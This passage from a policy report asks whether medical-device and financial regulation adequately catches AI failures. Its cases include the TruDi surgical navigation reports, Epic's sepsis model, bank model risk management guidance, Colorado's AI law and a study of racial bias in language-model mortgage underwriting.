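A tool that works badly for one group of patients may never be recalled, so it matters whether manufacturers test for this before sale and show the results.

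The public record seldom includes information by sex or age. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. The documents for 218 devices stated that there had been no study, and those for the other 180 did not specify. Of the 505 studies, 145 gave information by sex (about 16% of all the devices) and 117 by age (about 13%). Only 12 of the studies were randomised trials, and about half did not specify a design.

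These numbers come from public documents, and the FDA may have seen more than it published. AdvaMed told Congress that FDA review already considers unwanted bias, and it may do so even for devices whose summaries don't mention bias. But a hospital has only the public summary and whatever the manufacturer chooses to share. If the chest-scan tool does worse in one group, a hospital that mostly treats that group would want to know before buying it.

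An AI-specific duty would probably address this failure better. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system's instructions to state, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups of people. Manufacturers could argue that this information isn't appropriate for their system, but they would have to make that argument, whereas a general duty to be safe and effective lets them leave the subject out.

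### What injury reports can and cannot prove

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters (2026) examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker added machine learning in 2021, and by then the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

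The reports are unconfirmed and do not prove that AI caused the injuries. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that AI contributed to them. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the product when something went wrong.

The yearly number of reports rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA's database has no count of operations, so it can't show whether the rate rose. A controlled comparison of the old and new software might have shown this, but Reuters reports that the FDA does not require most AI devices to be tested on patients.

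Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming, but even those may not show that the AI failed. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed one such event and that some of the other reports were due to problems displaying the data. Medtronic may well be right, but it declined to explain each incident fully, and the public has only its account.

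The database was not designed to capture how AI fails. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined its reports on AI devices and found a lot of missing, vague or misleading information, and nothing about how representative the training data were. Complaints about AI are collected under device law, but an investigator has to look elsewhere to find out whether the model was at fault.

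### The sepsis model that skipped device review

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses data in the record to score each patient from 0 to 100, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not reviewed it as a medical device.

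In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, meaning the model had a 63% chance of scoring a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, compared with 50% for random scores. At the alert threshold they used, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, according to the website Patient Safety Solutions. For 1,000 stays with 70 sepsis cases, that means about 180 alerts, of which about 23 are correct, and about 47 missed cases.

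Epic had reported much better accuracy. The disagreement was partly over what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A warning is only useful if it comes early, and billing codes may show that a patient had sepsis but not when it started.

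The model's performance also varied between hospitals, and was worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that across external tests, the model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is quite good.

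In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The researchers found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group.

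The alerts remain a burden. To catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them. And the score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or bury its nurses in false alarms. (The study did not test whether the model saves lives.)

Independent researchers found the original problem three years after release, and the developer, Epic, then improved the product. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals on the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

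American law has since become clearer about such tools. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
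3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

The chest-scan tool fails the first condition, so it is a device. A sepsis model that works from the health record is a harder case, because the FDA says that vital signs taken at separate visits do not usually form a "pattern". Whether the model is a device depends on the fourth condition. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that a professional may not be able to review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, lists sepsis alerts among the guidance's examples of device functions.

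The FDA now claims authority over the kind of tool that Epic released in 2018, though it took much the same view in its 2022 guidance. The new guidance is non-binding, and Covington notes that it still doesn't specify which decisions are time-critical. It also relaxes control elsewhere. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation and meets the other conditions.

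Device review might not have caught the problem in 2018. A reviewer might have accepted a study of past patients that defined sepsis by billing codes, just as reviewers cleared many devices with no clinical study at all. But reviewers would at least have raised the question with Epic before hospitals started acting on the alerts.

### What happens when the model changes

Device makers said that existing change procedures could handle software that evolves. An example with invented figures shows how far this is true.

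The chest-scan tool finds 92% of lung cancers when it goes on sale. Two years later, some hospitals buy a new type of scanner, and the tool finds only 82% on the new scanner's images. The software hasn't changed, so no change procedure applies yet. The MDR's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, so it covers this drop. But the firm needs evidence to notice the drop, and complaints are unlikely to provide it. Suppose the firm's monitoring plan compares the tool's marks with later biopsy results, and the drop shows up after six months.

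The firm must first protect patients who are getting scans now. It might send hospitals a safety notice or disable the tool on the new scanner. Then it retrains the model with images from that scanner and tests the new version on patients whose scans it did not use in training:

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found on old scanners | 92% | 90% |
| Cancers found on new scanners | 82% | 91% |
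| Cancers found overall, if 40% of patients have the new scanner | 88% | 90.4% |

The retrained version is better overall and slightly worse for hospitals that kept their old scanners.

In the EU, the firm has to judge whether the change is significant, which broadly means whether it could affect the device's safety or performance, as this one obviously could. Under Annex IX of the MDR, a manufacturer whose device has its own technical documentation certificate must tell the notified body about such a change before making it. The notified body examines the plan and the test results, then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new conformity assessment. For many medium-risk devices, notified bodies examine the files of only a sample, and how closely they review a particular update depends more on the firm's quality system and its agreement with the notified body.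 A careful reviewer would ask about the two-point loss on old scanners. During the review, hospitals with the new scanner either do without the tool or use the worse version.

In the United States, a firm normally needs a new 510(k) submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan can make that submission unnecessary. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The chest-scan firm could have included a plan in its original submission to retrain the model for new scanners, stating how it would collect the images and what results a new version must achieve before release.

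Those release criteria determine whether the firm can release the new version. If the plan requires only that the tool find at least 90% of cancers overall, the firm can release it at once. If the plan also forbids a loss of more than one percentage point on any type of scanner, the new version fails, and the firm must retrain it again or send the FDA a new submission. A plan with only an overall target would let the firm release a version that finds more cancers in some patients but fewer in others, without the FDA reviewing that tradeoff.

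Change control is probably the strongest part of the industry's case. In both systems someone outside the firm can examine a risky update, and the American plan allows this without forcing a wait each time. The MDR of 2017 has no equivalent of that plan, but the AI Act has something close. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and they formed part of the original assessment. On this point the AI Act may suit developers better than the MDR, which they wanted to keep.

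Neither procedure would have discovered the drop to 82%, however. That was a job for monitoring, and the firm writes its own monitoring plan.

### What critics say is missing

In March 2026, when Parliament was considering whether to move medical devices out of the AI Act's main regime, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* argued against the move. It said that device law does not fully address biased training data or unequal outcomes across patient groups, and that it places no duties comparable to the AI Act's on hospitals that use AI.

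The industry replies that general safety duties already cover the first two points. Annex I of the MDR requires that devices perform as intended, that their risks be acceptable when weighed against their benefits, and that manufacturers develop software according to the state of the art. A notified body could cite these requirements to reject a tool that finds only 70% of cancers in one group of patients.

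MDCG 2025-6, guidance that the EU's device authorities and the Artificial Intelligence Board issued jointly in June 2025, is a useful test of this reply. It favours the industry on procedure, and Health Action International itself cites it to show that the two laws can work together. But it also contains the statement quoted earlier that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, which supports the critics on substance. The guidance isn't binding, and the AI Act created one of the two bodies that issued it. The other, however, is the device authorities' own group, which had no obvious reason to understate what device law covers.

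The general duty can miss gaps in training data, because device law mostly judges a product by its performance. Suppose the chest-scan firm takes all its scans from five hospitals in wealthy areas, then trains the model on some and tests it on the rest. Any group missing from the training data will also be missing from the test, and the tool will pass. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to examine where its data came from and what gaps they have, which might expose the problem before testing. A good notified body could ask for the same thing under the MDR, but no rule requires it to.

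Existing law can address unequal outcomes more easily, because clinical evaluation has to cover the patients for whom the manufacturer intends the device. It is unclear how well this works in practice. The FDA can also rely on a general duty, but under it fewer than a third of the reported clinical studies gave public results by sex.

### Who watches the hospital?

Medical device law also differs from the AI Act in who has duties. The German Medical Association pointed out in July that the MDR has no concept of a deployer (Bundesärztekammer, 2026). The AI Act does, and Article 26 requires a hospital that uses high-risk AI to assign human oversight, check the input data it controls, monitor the system and report serious incidents. Those duties would no longer apply if medical devices left the main part of the AI Act.

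Under its proposal to revise the MDR, the Commission would only have to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing AI requirements into device law. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) objected that this wording permits lower standards. It asked lawmakers to make the Commission adopt the requirements outright, add the deployer duties, and delay any move until the new rules were in force. Doctors have an interest here because they are responsible for the diagnosis whatever the software suggests. But they were unusual among the groups in this dispute in asking to keep duties that fall partly on their own workplaces.

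Other laws fill some of the gap. Germany's national ordinance on operating medical devices requires hospitals to ensure that the people who use a device have the right training. Data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Palmieri (2024), in *The Renewed EU Legal Framework for Medical AI*, reads this as requiring a doctor with real power to question the system's output, rather than one who merely watches it decide. Palmieri also argues that such rights depend on how developers design the system, which data protection law does not control in detail. None of these laws clearly requires a hospital to check whether a model works on its own patients.

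The Epic case suggests that this check matters most. The right threshold for the second version differed so much between hospitals that the developer could not have set one for all of them, and Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. Yet Article 26 might not require that either. It requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so if the instructions don't mention local testing, a hospital could comply without doing any. A large teaching hospital can run its own validation study, but a small one may have nobody who knows how. The American Hospital Association's wish to leave monitoring to manufacturers therefore looks more reasonable, although a manufacturer can't do it without the hospital's data.

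### Rule, enforcement or scope

A medical AI failure is a reason to pass a new AI law only if that law would make a difference, which depends on why existing medical device law fell short.

Sometimes the rule itself is inadequate. The MDR does not require manufacturers to check their training data for gaps, and the 510(k) route does not generally require a clinical study. New duties could help, whether lawmakers put them in an AI law or in device law.

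Sometimes the rule is adequate but the regulator lacks the staff to apply it. Reuters, which interviewed five current and former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices, reported that one FDA unit lost about 15 of its roughly 40 people in early 2025. Its scientists tested the models that firms submitted by trying to break them. Another unit, which wrote policy on AI devices, lost about a third of its 30 staff. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workload had since nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting. An AI law would not have fixed the staff shortage, and might have made it worse by giving the remaining reviewers more to check. Europe's notified bodies will have the same problem if they cannot hire people who understand machine learning.

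Finally, a product can fall outside the law. Epic's first model is the clearest example, at least until the FDA's 2022 guidance. Models that hospitals build for themselves are another. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for those that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Software that schedules appointments diagnoses nothing, but it can also keep some patients from getting care, as Palmieri notes. The developer of a general chatbot that answers health questions may declare no medical purpose for it.

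The industry's argument is weakest where medical device law does not apply to an AI system at all, but the AI Act does not close all of these gaps. It lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk whether or not they are medical devices, but an ordinary scheduling tool would usually not be high-risk. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a European hospital can, on certain conditions, build a scan reader purely for its own use without involving a notified body. Since Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes high-risk status depend on a third-party assessment, that scan reader would probably avoid the Act's high-risk duties as well.

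## What did banks and insurers argue, and did financial rules catch AI failures?

Banks had a stronger case than device makers when they told lawmakers that existing rules cover AI. Lenders have scored borrowers with statistical models for decades, and since 2011 American supervisors have had guidance on how banks should build, test and monitor their models. Banks could also cite discrimination law, which applies to the lending decisions themselves.

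### What banks and insurers asked for

The European Banking Federation's *Proposal for a regulation laying down harmonised rules on AI Act* (2021) welcomed the Commission's draft but asked for proportionate requirements, coherence with sectoral rules and "no duplication". This was a smaller request than that of MedTech Europe, which had sought an exclusion a year earlier. A bank can accept an AI duty and still object to documenting the same test twice. The federation also wanted a level regulatory playing field, according to FinTech Futures' *Regulate or ban*. That request has some merit because many lenders are not banks and have no banking supervisor.

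Three years later the Commission asked specifically about AI in finance. AFME, which represents wholesale banks, replied that many of the risks were not new and that its members had mature ways of managing them (Finextra, *AFME responds for European Commission's consultation on AI*). Banks often use "three lines of defence", in which the business unit running a system manages its risks, a separate risk department checks that work, and internal audit checks both. AFME's members therefore did not want additional financial regulation for AI. BETTER FINANCE (2024), which represents individual investors, agreed in its response to the same consultation that AI must comply with existing financial law, but saw a need for clarity about uses outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

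Insurers had more at stake in how lawmakers defined that category. Regulation Tomorrow reported that Insurance Europe, the industry's trade association, welcomed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI. The Commission's 2021 draft did not list any insurance use as high-risk, but member states then proposed adding some. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, asked lawmakers in its *Letter to co-legislators on the AI Act* (2022) to leave insurance off the list "at this stage" and let insurance law specify the details. This request is more credible from EIOPA than from an insurer, because EIOPA knows the rules and does not pay to comply with them, though it has an interest in keeping insurance under insurance supervisors.

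Insurance Europe cited EIOPA's view and also drew on Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' financial soundness. Supervisors already approve the models that calculate how much capital an insurer must hold. These models use non-personal data, so Insurance Europe said they pose no discrimination risk and should be outside the AI Act. That seems right. The association also argued that insurance AI should not be treated as high-risk because Solvency II has detailed provisions on data quality, validation and calibration. However, lawmakers wrote those provisions mainly for reserves and capital, so Solvency II is much less detailed about models that price life insurance, which are more likely to treat a customer unfairly.

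Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In October 2022 the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked the industry how existing rules applied to AI, in a discussion paper, DP5/22. A year later they summarised the 54 responses in a feedback statement, FS2/23. Respondents generally thought that AI could be handled by existing governance, including the Senior Managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm. They saw little use in a regulatory definition of AI. But they found regulation fragmented, and wanted more guidance on models and data from outside suppliers.

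In the United States, the Treasury asked for comments on AI in finance in 2024, and in a report that December it recommended more work on possible gaps in existing frameworks. In 2025, the White House's science office asked more broadly about federal rules that hinder AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), the trade group for retail banks, replied that the government should clarify how existing guidance on models and outside suppliers applies to banks, non-banks and their service providers. It also wanted agencies to train their staff to "alleviate ungrounded concerns about AI use". The association assumed that the existing guidance is the right tool, but asking how it applies to AI is in tension with any claim that it plainly covers AI already.

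### What they obtained in Europe

Banks obtained deemed compliance for most of the AI Act's quality-management duty, as described earlier. They also got several smaller adjustments:

| Duty in the AI Act | How it works for a financial firm |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation and logs | The firm keeps them among the records that financial law already requires |
| Monitoring by a firm that uses high-risk AI | Following financial governance rules fulfils the duty |
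| Reporting serious incidents | If the provider has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations need a report under the Act |
| Enforcement | The financial supervisor does it by default, though a member state may choose another authority |

Some of these adjustments weaken the requirements much more than others. A bank that files its logs with its other records still has to keep logs. The monitoring clause weakens the requirements more, because a bank can follow its governance rules without watching its credit model closely.

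The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained deemed compliance for banks, five months before the European Banking Federation replied to the draft, so the federation can't be credited with the whole outcome. Lawmakers later extended the treatment to other financial firms, including insurers.

AI that assesses an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but lawmakers also added an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. The exception makes sense because a bank that explains its fraud checks in detail helps fraudsters. But a fraud model can also stop someone from getting a loan or using their account, and a customer it wrongly flags may find the result harder to challenge than a low credit score.

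Insurers got a mixed result. The recitals exclude the capital models that Insurance Europe was worried about from the high-risk category. The final high-risk list, which EIOPA's *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector* explains, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It omits motor insurance, home insurance and claims handling.

The main requirements survive for the uses that are on the list. From December 2027, a bank that develops its own credit-scoring AI must still examine the training data for bias, design the system for human oversight and test its accuracy. Banks therefore obtained much less than the car makers in Section B, and they kept asking for more. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments on the European Commission's proposal from 19 November 2025* covers the overlap with existing requirements, the use of established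 reporting channels, and the relationship between the impact assessments under data protection law and the AI Act. Insurance Europe warned of dual supervision in countries where one authority enforces the AI Act and another enforces insurance law. In April 2026, EIOPA's *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* proposed clarifying how the Act applies to insurers. The EU had thus not fully settled the overlap almost two years after the Act entered into force.

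### How Colorado gave an exemption and took it back

Most American exemptions are in state law. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, treats a federally insured bank as complying with its ban on discriminatory AI if the bank follows banking law.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated high-risk systems that make "consequential decisions", including those on loans and insurance. According to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*, a bank could claim full compliance if a banking regulator examined it under guidance "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the Act. A similar clause for insurers referred to a 2021 Colorado statute against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms and external data. This clause had a firmer basis because the statute deals with algorithms directly and the state's insurance regulator has written rules under it.

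The banks' clause required equivalence, which looked strict, but it did not name the guidance or specify who would make the comparison. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also describes a contradiction in the original law, which focused on decisions in areas such as finance and healthcare but exempted many of the organisations that make them.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law with narrower rules on automated decision-making. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the new law removes the conditional exemptions for federally regulated firms and applies to many of them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by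 the AI company xAI could delay it.

Banks lost their exemption from Colorado's AI law, but the law now requires much less. Legislators dropped mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, and added accommodations for insurers and creditors, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. One of these, Cooley explains, is a safe harbour under which a lender meets the state's notice duty by sending a rejected applicant the notice that federal credit law requires.

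The exemption once covered a whole firm, but now in effect covers a single duty. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, consumers can ask for correction of wrong personal data, and for meaningful human review after an adverse decision. The safe harbour concerns disclosure, so it does not seem to remove those rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

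The new law helps individuals more than it helps regulators. A rejected applicant can find out that the lender used the wrong income figure, but nobody can tell from one rejection that a model rejects Black applicants more often than similar white applicants. Detecting that disparity requires comparing thousands of decisions, which an impact assessment might have done.

### How model risk management works

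When American banks say that existing rules cover AI, they often mean model risk management, which is the internal testing, documentation and independent review that supervisors expect for quantitative models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the approach in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. All three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

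The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the basic sequence of the old one:

1. The bank states what the model is for and records it in an inventory.
2. Developers choose the data and method, then test whether the model performs as intended.
3. Reviewers validate the model, usually before first use. They examine whether its design makes sense and compare its outputs with real outcomes.
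4. Staff use the model within its known limits. Extending it to a new purpose calls for more analysis.
5. The bank monitors performance, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if it deteriorates.

At each of these steps, the bank is supposed to apply "effective challenge", which is criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get it changed.

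The revision loosened this approach considerably. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the new text lets them decide how often. The old guidance applied broadly, with little distinction by bank size, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Most importantly, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance itself is not enforceable, though supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

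A footnote also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope.

The exclusion weakened the industry's argument within weeks. In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, the Consumer Bankers Association explained that banks had largely managed AI under two frameworks, one for models and one for outside suppliers, and noted that regulators had just excluded generative and agentic AI from the framework for models. The framework for suppliers is also changing. Consumer Bankers Association (2026) proposed reforms to it in May, after a roundtable that included banks, AI providers and current and former agency officials. In November the agencies were still taking comments on new draft guidance (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed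 third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

A reasonable defence of the exclusion is that supervisors who applied the old steps mechanically to a chatbot might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety, and that the agencies said they would soon ask for information on AI. But they had already asked in 2021, as the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* records. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the new guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted an assessment of whether the guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

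### A credit model goes through the steps

Suppose a large bank builds a machine-learning model to predict whether applicants for personal loans will default. The model isn't generative, so the guidance applies.

The bank records that the model is for personal loans. Its developers train it on loans from 2018 to 2023 and test it on loans from 2024. Reviewers who did not build the model ask why it uses each piece of information and compare it with a simpler model. They approve it for loans of up to $30,000.

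In the first year, 10,000 people apply. The bank lends to 7,000 of them, and the model predicts that 280 (4%) will default; 287 do. Unemployment then rises, and the next year 420 (6%) of another 7,000 borrowers default. The bank finds the difference through monitoring and recalibrates the model.

That is a good response to distribution shift, and probably a faster one than the chest-scan firm could manage, because a bank always learns when a borrower stops paying, while a hospital may never learn that a tool missed a cancer. The bank also has a strong motive to look, since it bears the losses.

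The steps protect rejected applicants much less well. Perhaps 2,600 of the 3,000 would have repaid, but the bank cannot know because it never lent to them. Reviewers can compare the model's predictions with real outcomes only for borrowers, so the model can greatly overestimate the risk of lending to some applicants without the error appearing in the default figures.

The model can also be accurate while treating groups differently. Suppose 8,000 of the applicants belong to one ethnic group and 2,000 to another, and the bank approves 6,000 of the first (75%) and 1,000 of the second (50%). If the model predicts defaults equally accurately for borrowers in both groups, it can pass every step above. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank that reads this narrowly would count unfair rejections as a model risk only if they might lead to a lawsuit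 or lost business.

Discrimination law, chiefly the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, determines whether the 25-point gap is lawful. Many large banks run separate fair-lending tests for this reason. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring among the documents the agencies rescinded in April. The bulletin's appendix had covered compliance as well as financial soundness, so supervisors removed one of the few texts that dealt with the model and the decision together.

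### A purchased language model goes through the steps

The same bank now buys access to a large language model from an AI company. The model reads applicants' payslips, bank statements and covering letters, then drafts a recommendation for a loan officer. Under the footnote, the guidance doesn't apply. Suppose the bank follows the guidance's principles anyway.

Validating the model is harder than stating its purpose, although staff may be tempted to use it for the many other things it can do. The guidance says that a bank should understand a vendor model's design and development data, but acknowledges that vendors may keep these secret. *Validating Vendor Models*, by RiskSpan, a firm that does such reviews, lists the usual obstacles, such as having no access to the developers, the code or the training data. Conventional vendor models already had these problems. With a language model, the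 training data may include a large share of the public internet, and the bank can't check how that text describes different groups of borrowers.

The bank can still test what the model does. It might take 1,000 old applications and submit each one twice, changing only the applicant's name. If the recommendation changes in 40 pairs, with 30 favouring a name common among white Americans and 10 favouring a name common among Black Americans, the net gap is 20 approvals, or two percentage points. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the bank also has to repeat the test to rule out chance.

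The bank obtained this useful evidence without seeing the training data, but the bank can't trace the gap to its cause or retrain the model. It can change the instructions, restrict the model to summarising documents, or find another supplier. If the AI company updates the model, the bank has to test it again, but it may not hear about the update.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI. OCC (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence", from a recent executive order, to mean AI in general. The framework suggests more human oversight, testing and restrictions where a failure would do more harm. Its best point is that risk depends on what a system has permission to do. A simple program that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced one that only drafts memos.

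The framework deals with several of the problems above. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider whether its data are representative, and may adapt validation to models that a supplier continuously updates. Morrison Foerster says the framework does not set expectations for banks or create enforceable requirements, so these steps are optional. The framework can still influence banks, because a bank that knows what an examiner will ask tends to prepare an answer.

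State supervisors have been working on the same problem. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, had published questions and risk tiers for examiners. These efforts support the claim that existing bodies should enforce AI duties, but they offer little support for the claim that existing guidance was sufficient. Supervisors would have had less reason to write new material if the guidance had been sufficient.

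### What happened when lenders' models came under suspicion

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained online that Apple Card had offered him 20 times the credit limit it offered his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

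The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Spouses who share finances may still have different incomes, debts and credit histories, and the bank could point to such factors to explain its decisions. The department did find shortcomings in customer service and transparency, because applicants had struggled to learn the reasons for their results.

This is decent evidence that regulators can apply existing law to a model. An investigator with legal powers got the data, tested the allegation and reached an answer. But the investigation took about 16 months and a lot of publicity, and an ordinary applicant could not have done it. The finding also covered only legality. If women have thinner credit histories because family accounts were once in their husbands' names, a lender can lawfully use those histories, even though this perpetuates the older inequality.

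In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender, over its underwriting, including its AI models. The attorney general alleged that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement required Earnest to set up governance and testing for its models, but no court ruled on the allegations.

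A college's default rate shows how a model can pass model risk management and still break discrimination law. The figure may really help to predict defaults, so a reviewer who cares about accuracy would have a reason to keep it. American law calls the problem disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. (Another part of the case concerned a rule that automatically rejected applicants with certain immigration statuses. That takes one line of ordinary code, and no AI.)

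Existing law corrected this failure, but only after people had applied for loans. An AI-specific duty to test would probably have helped, because Earnest was not a bank and so the supervisors' model guidance did not apply to it directly. A regulator can also enforce a testing duty more easily than a ban on discrimination, because it only has to ask for the test results instead of assembling the evidence of harm itself.

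The coverage that Massachusetts relied on can also shrink. In the same month as the settlement, the OCC told its examiners to stop examining national banks for disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act was still in force, but one of the main bodies checking for this kind of violation had stopped. A lawmaker who exempts banks from an AI law because supervisors already check for bias is relying on them to continue.

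The evidence from insurance is less settled. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated claims screening subjects them to more scrutiny and delay than white homeowners. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, which means the judge found that part legally plausible but did not decide whether it was true. In Europe, the AI Act's high-risk list would not cover such a system, because the list leaves out both home insurance and claims handling. Discrimination, data protection and insurance law would still apply to insurers there.

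### What experiments found in language models

Regulators can test language models for racial disparities in lending before anyone files a lawsuit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

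The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. The researchers estimated that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant, and about 30 points higher to get the same rate. The gaps were largest for applicants with low scores and for riskier loans. They appeared in models from three leading companies.

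A simple instruction to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates. This is encouraging, but the improvement depends on a sentence in the prompt that a bank employee could delete without changing the model. A review that approved the model without examining the prompt would have missed the most important factor in these results.

The experiment shows that a bank can find this kind of discrimination with a fairly cheap test. It does not show that banks discriminate in this way, because a lender would normally withhold an applicant's race from the model (though a name or address can hint at it), a loan officer might overrule the recommendation, and the models tested are now old. Discrimination law gives banks a reason to run such a test, but the April 2026 guidance does not, because it excludes generative models.

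Even the industry accepts that experience with older models has limits. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Insurance Europe agreed that generative and agentic AI raise different considerations from traditional tools. But it warned that too much emphasis on the new risks could discourage firms from using these newer forms of AI.

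### Why the European Banking Authority and British MPs reached different answers

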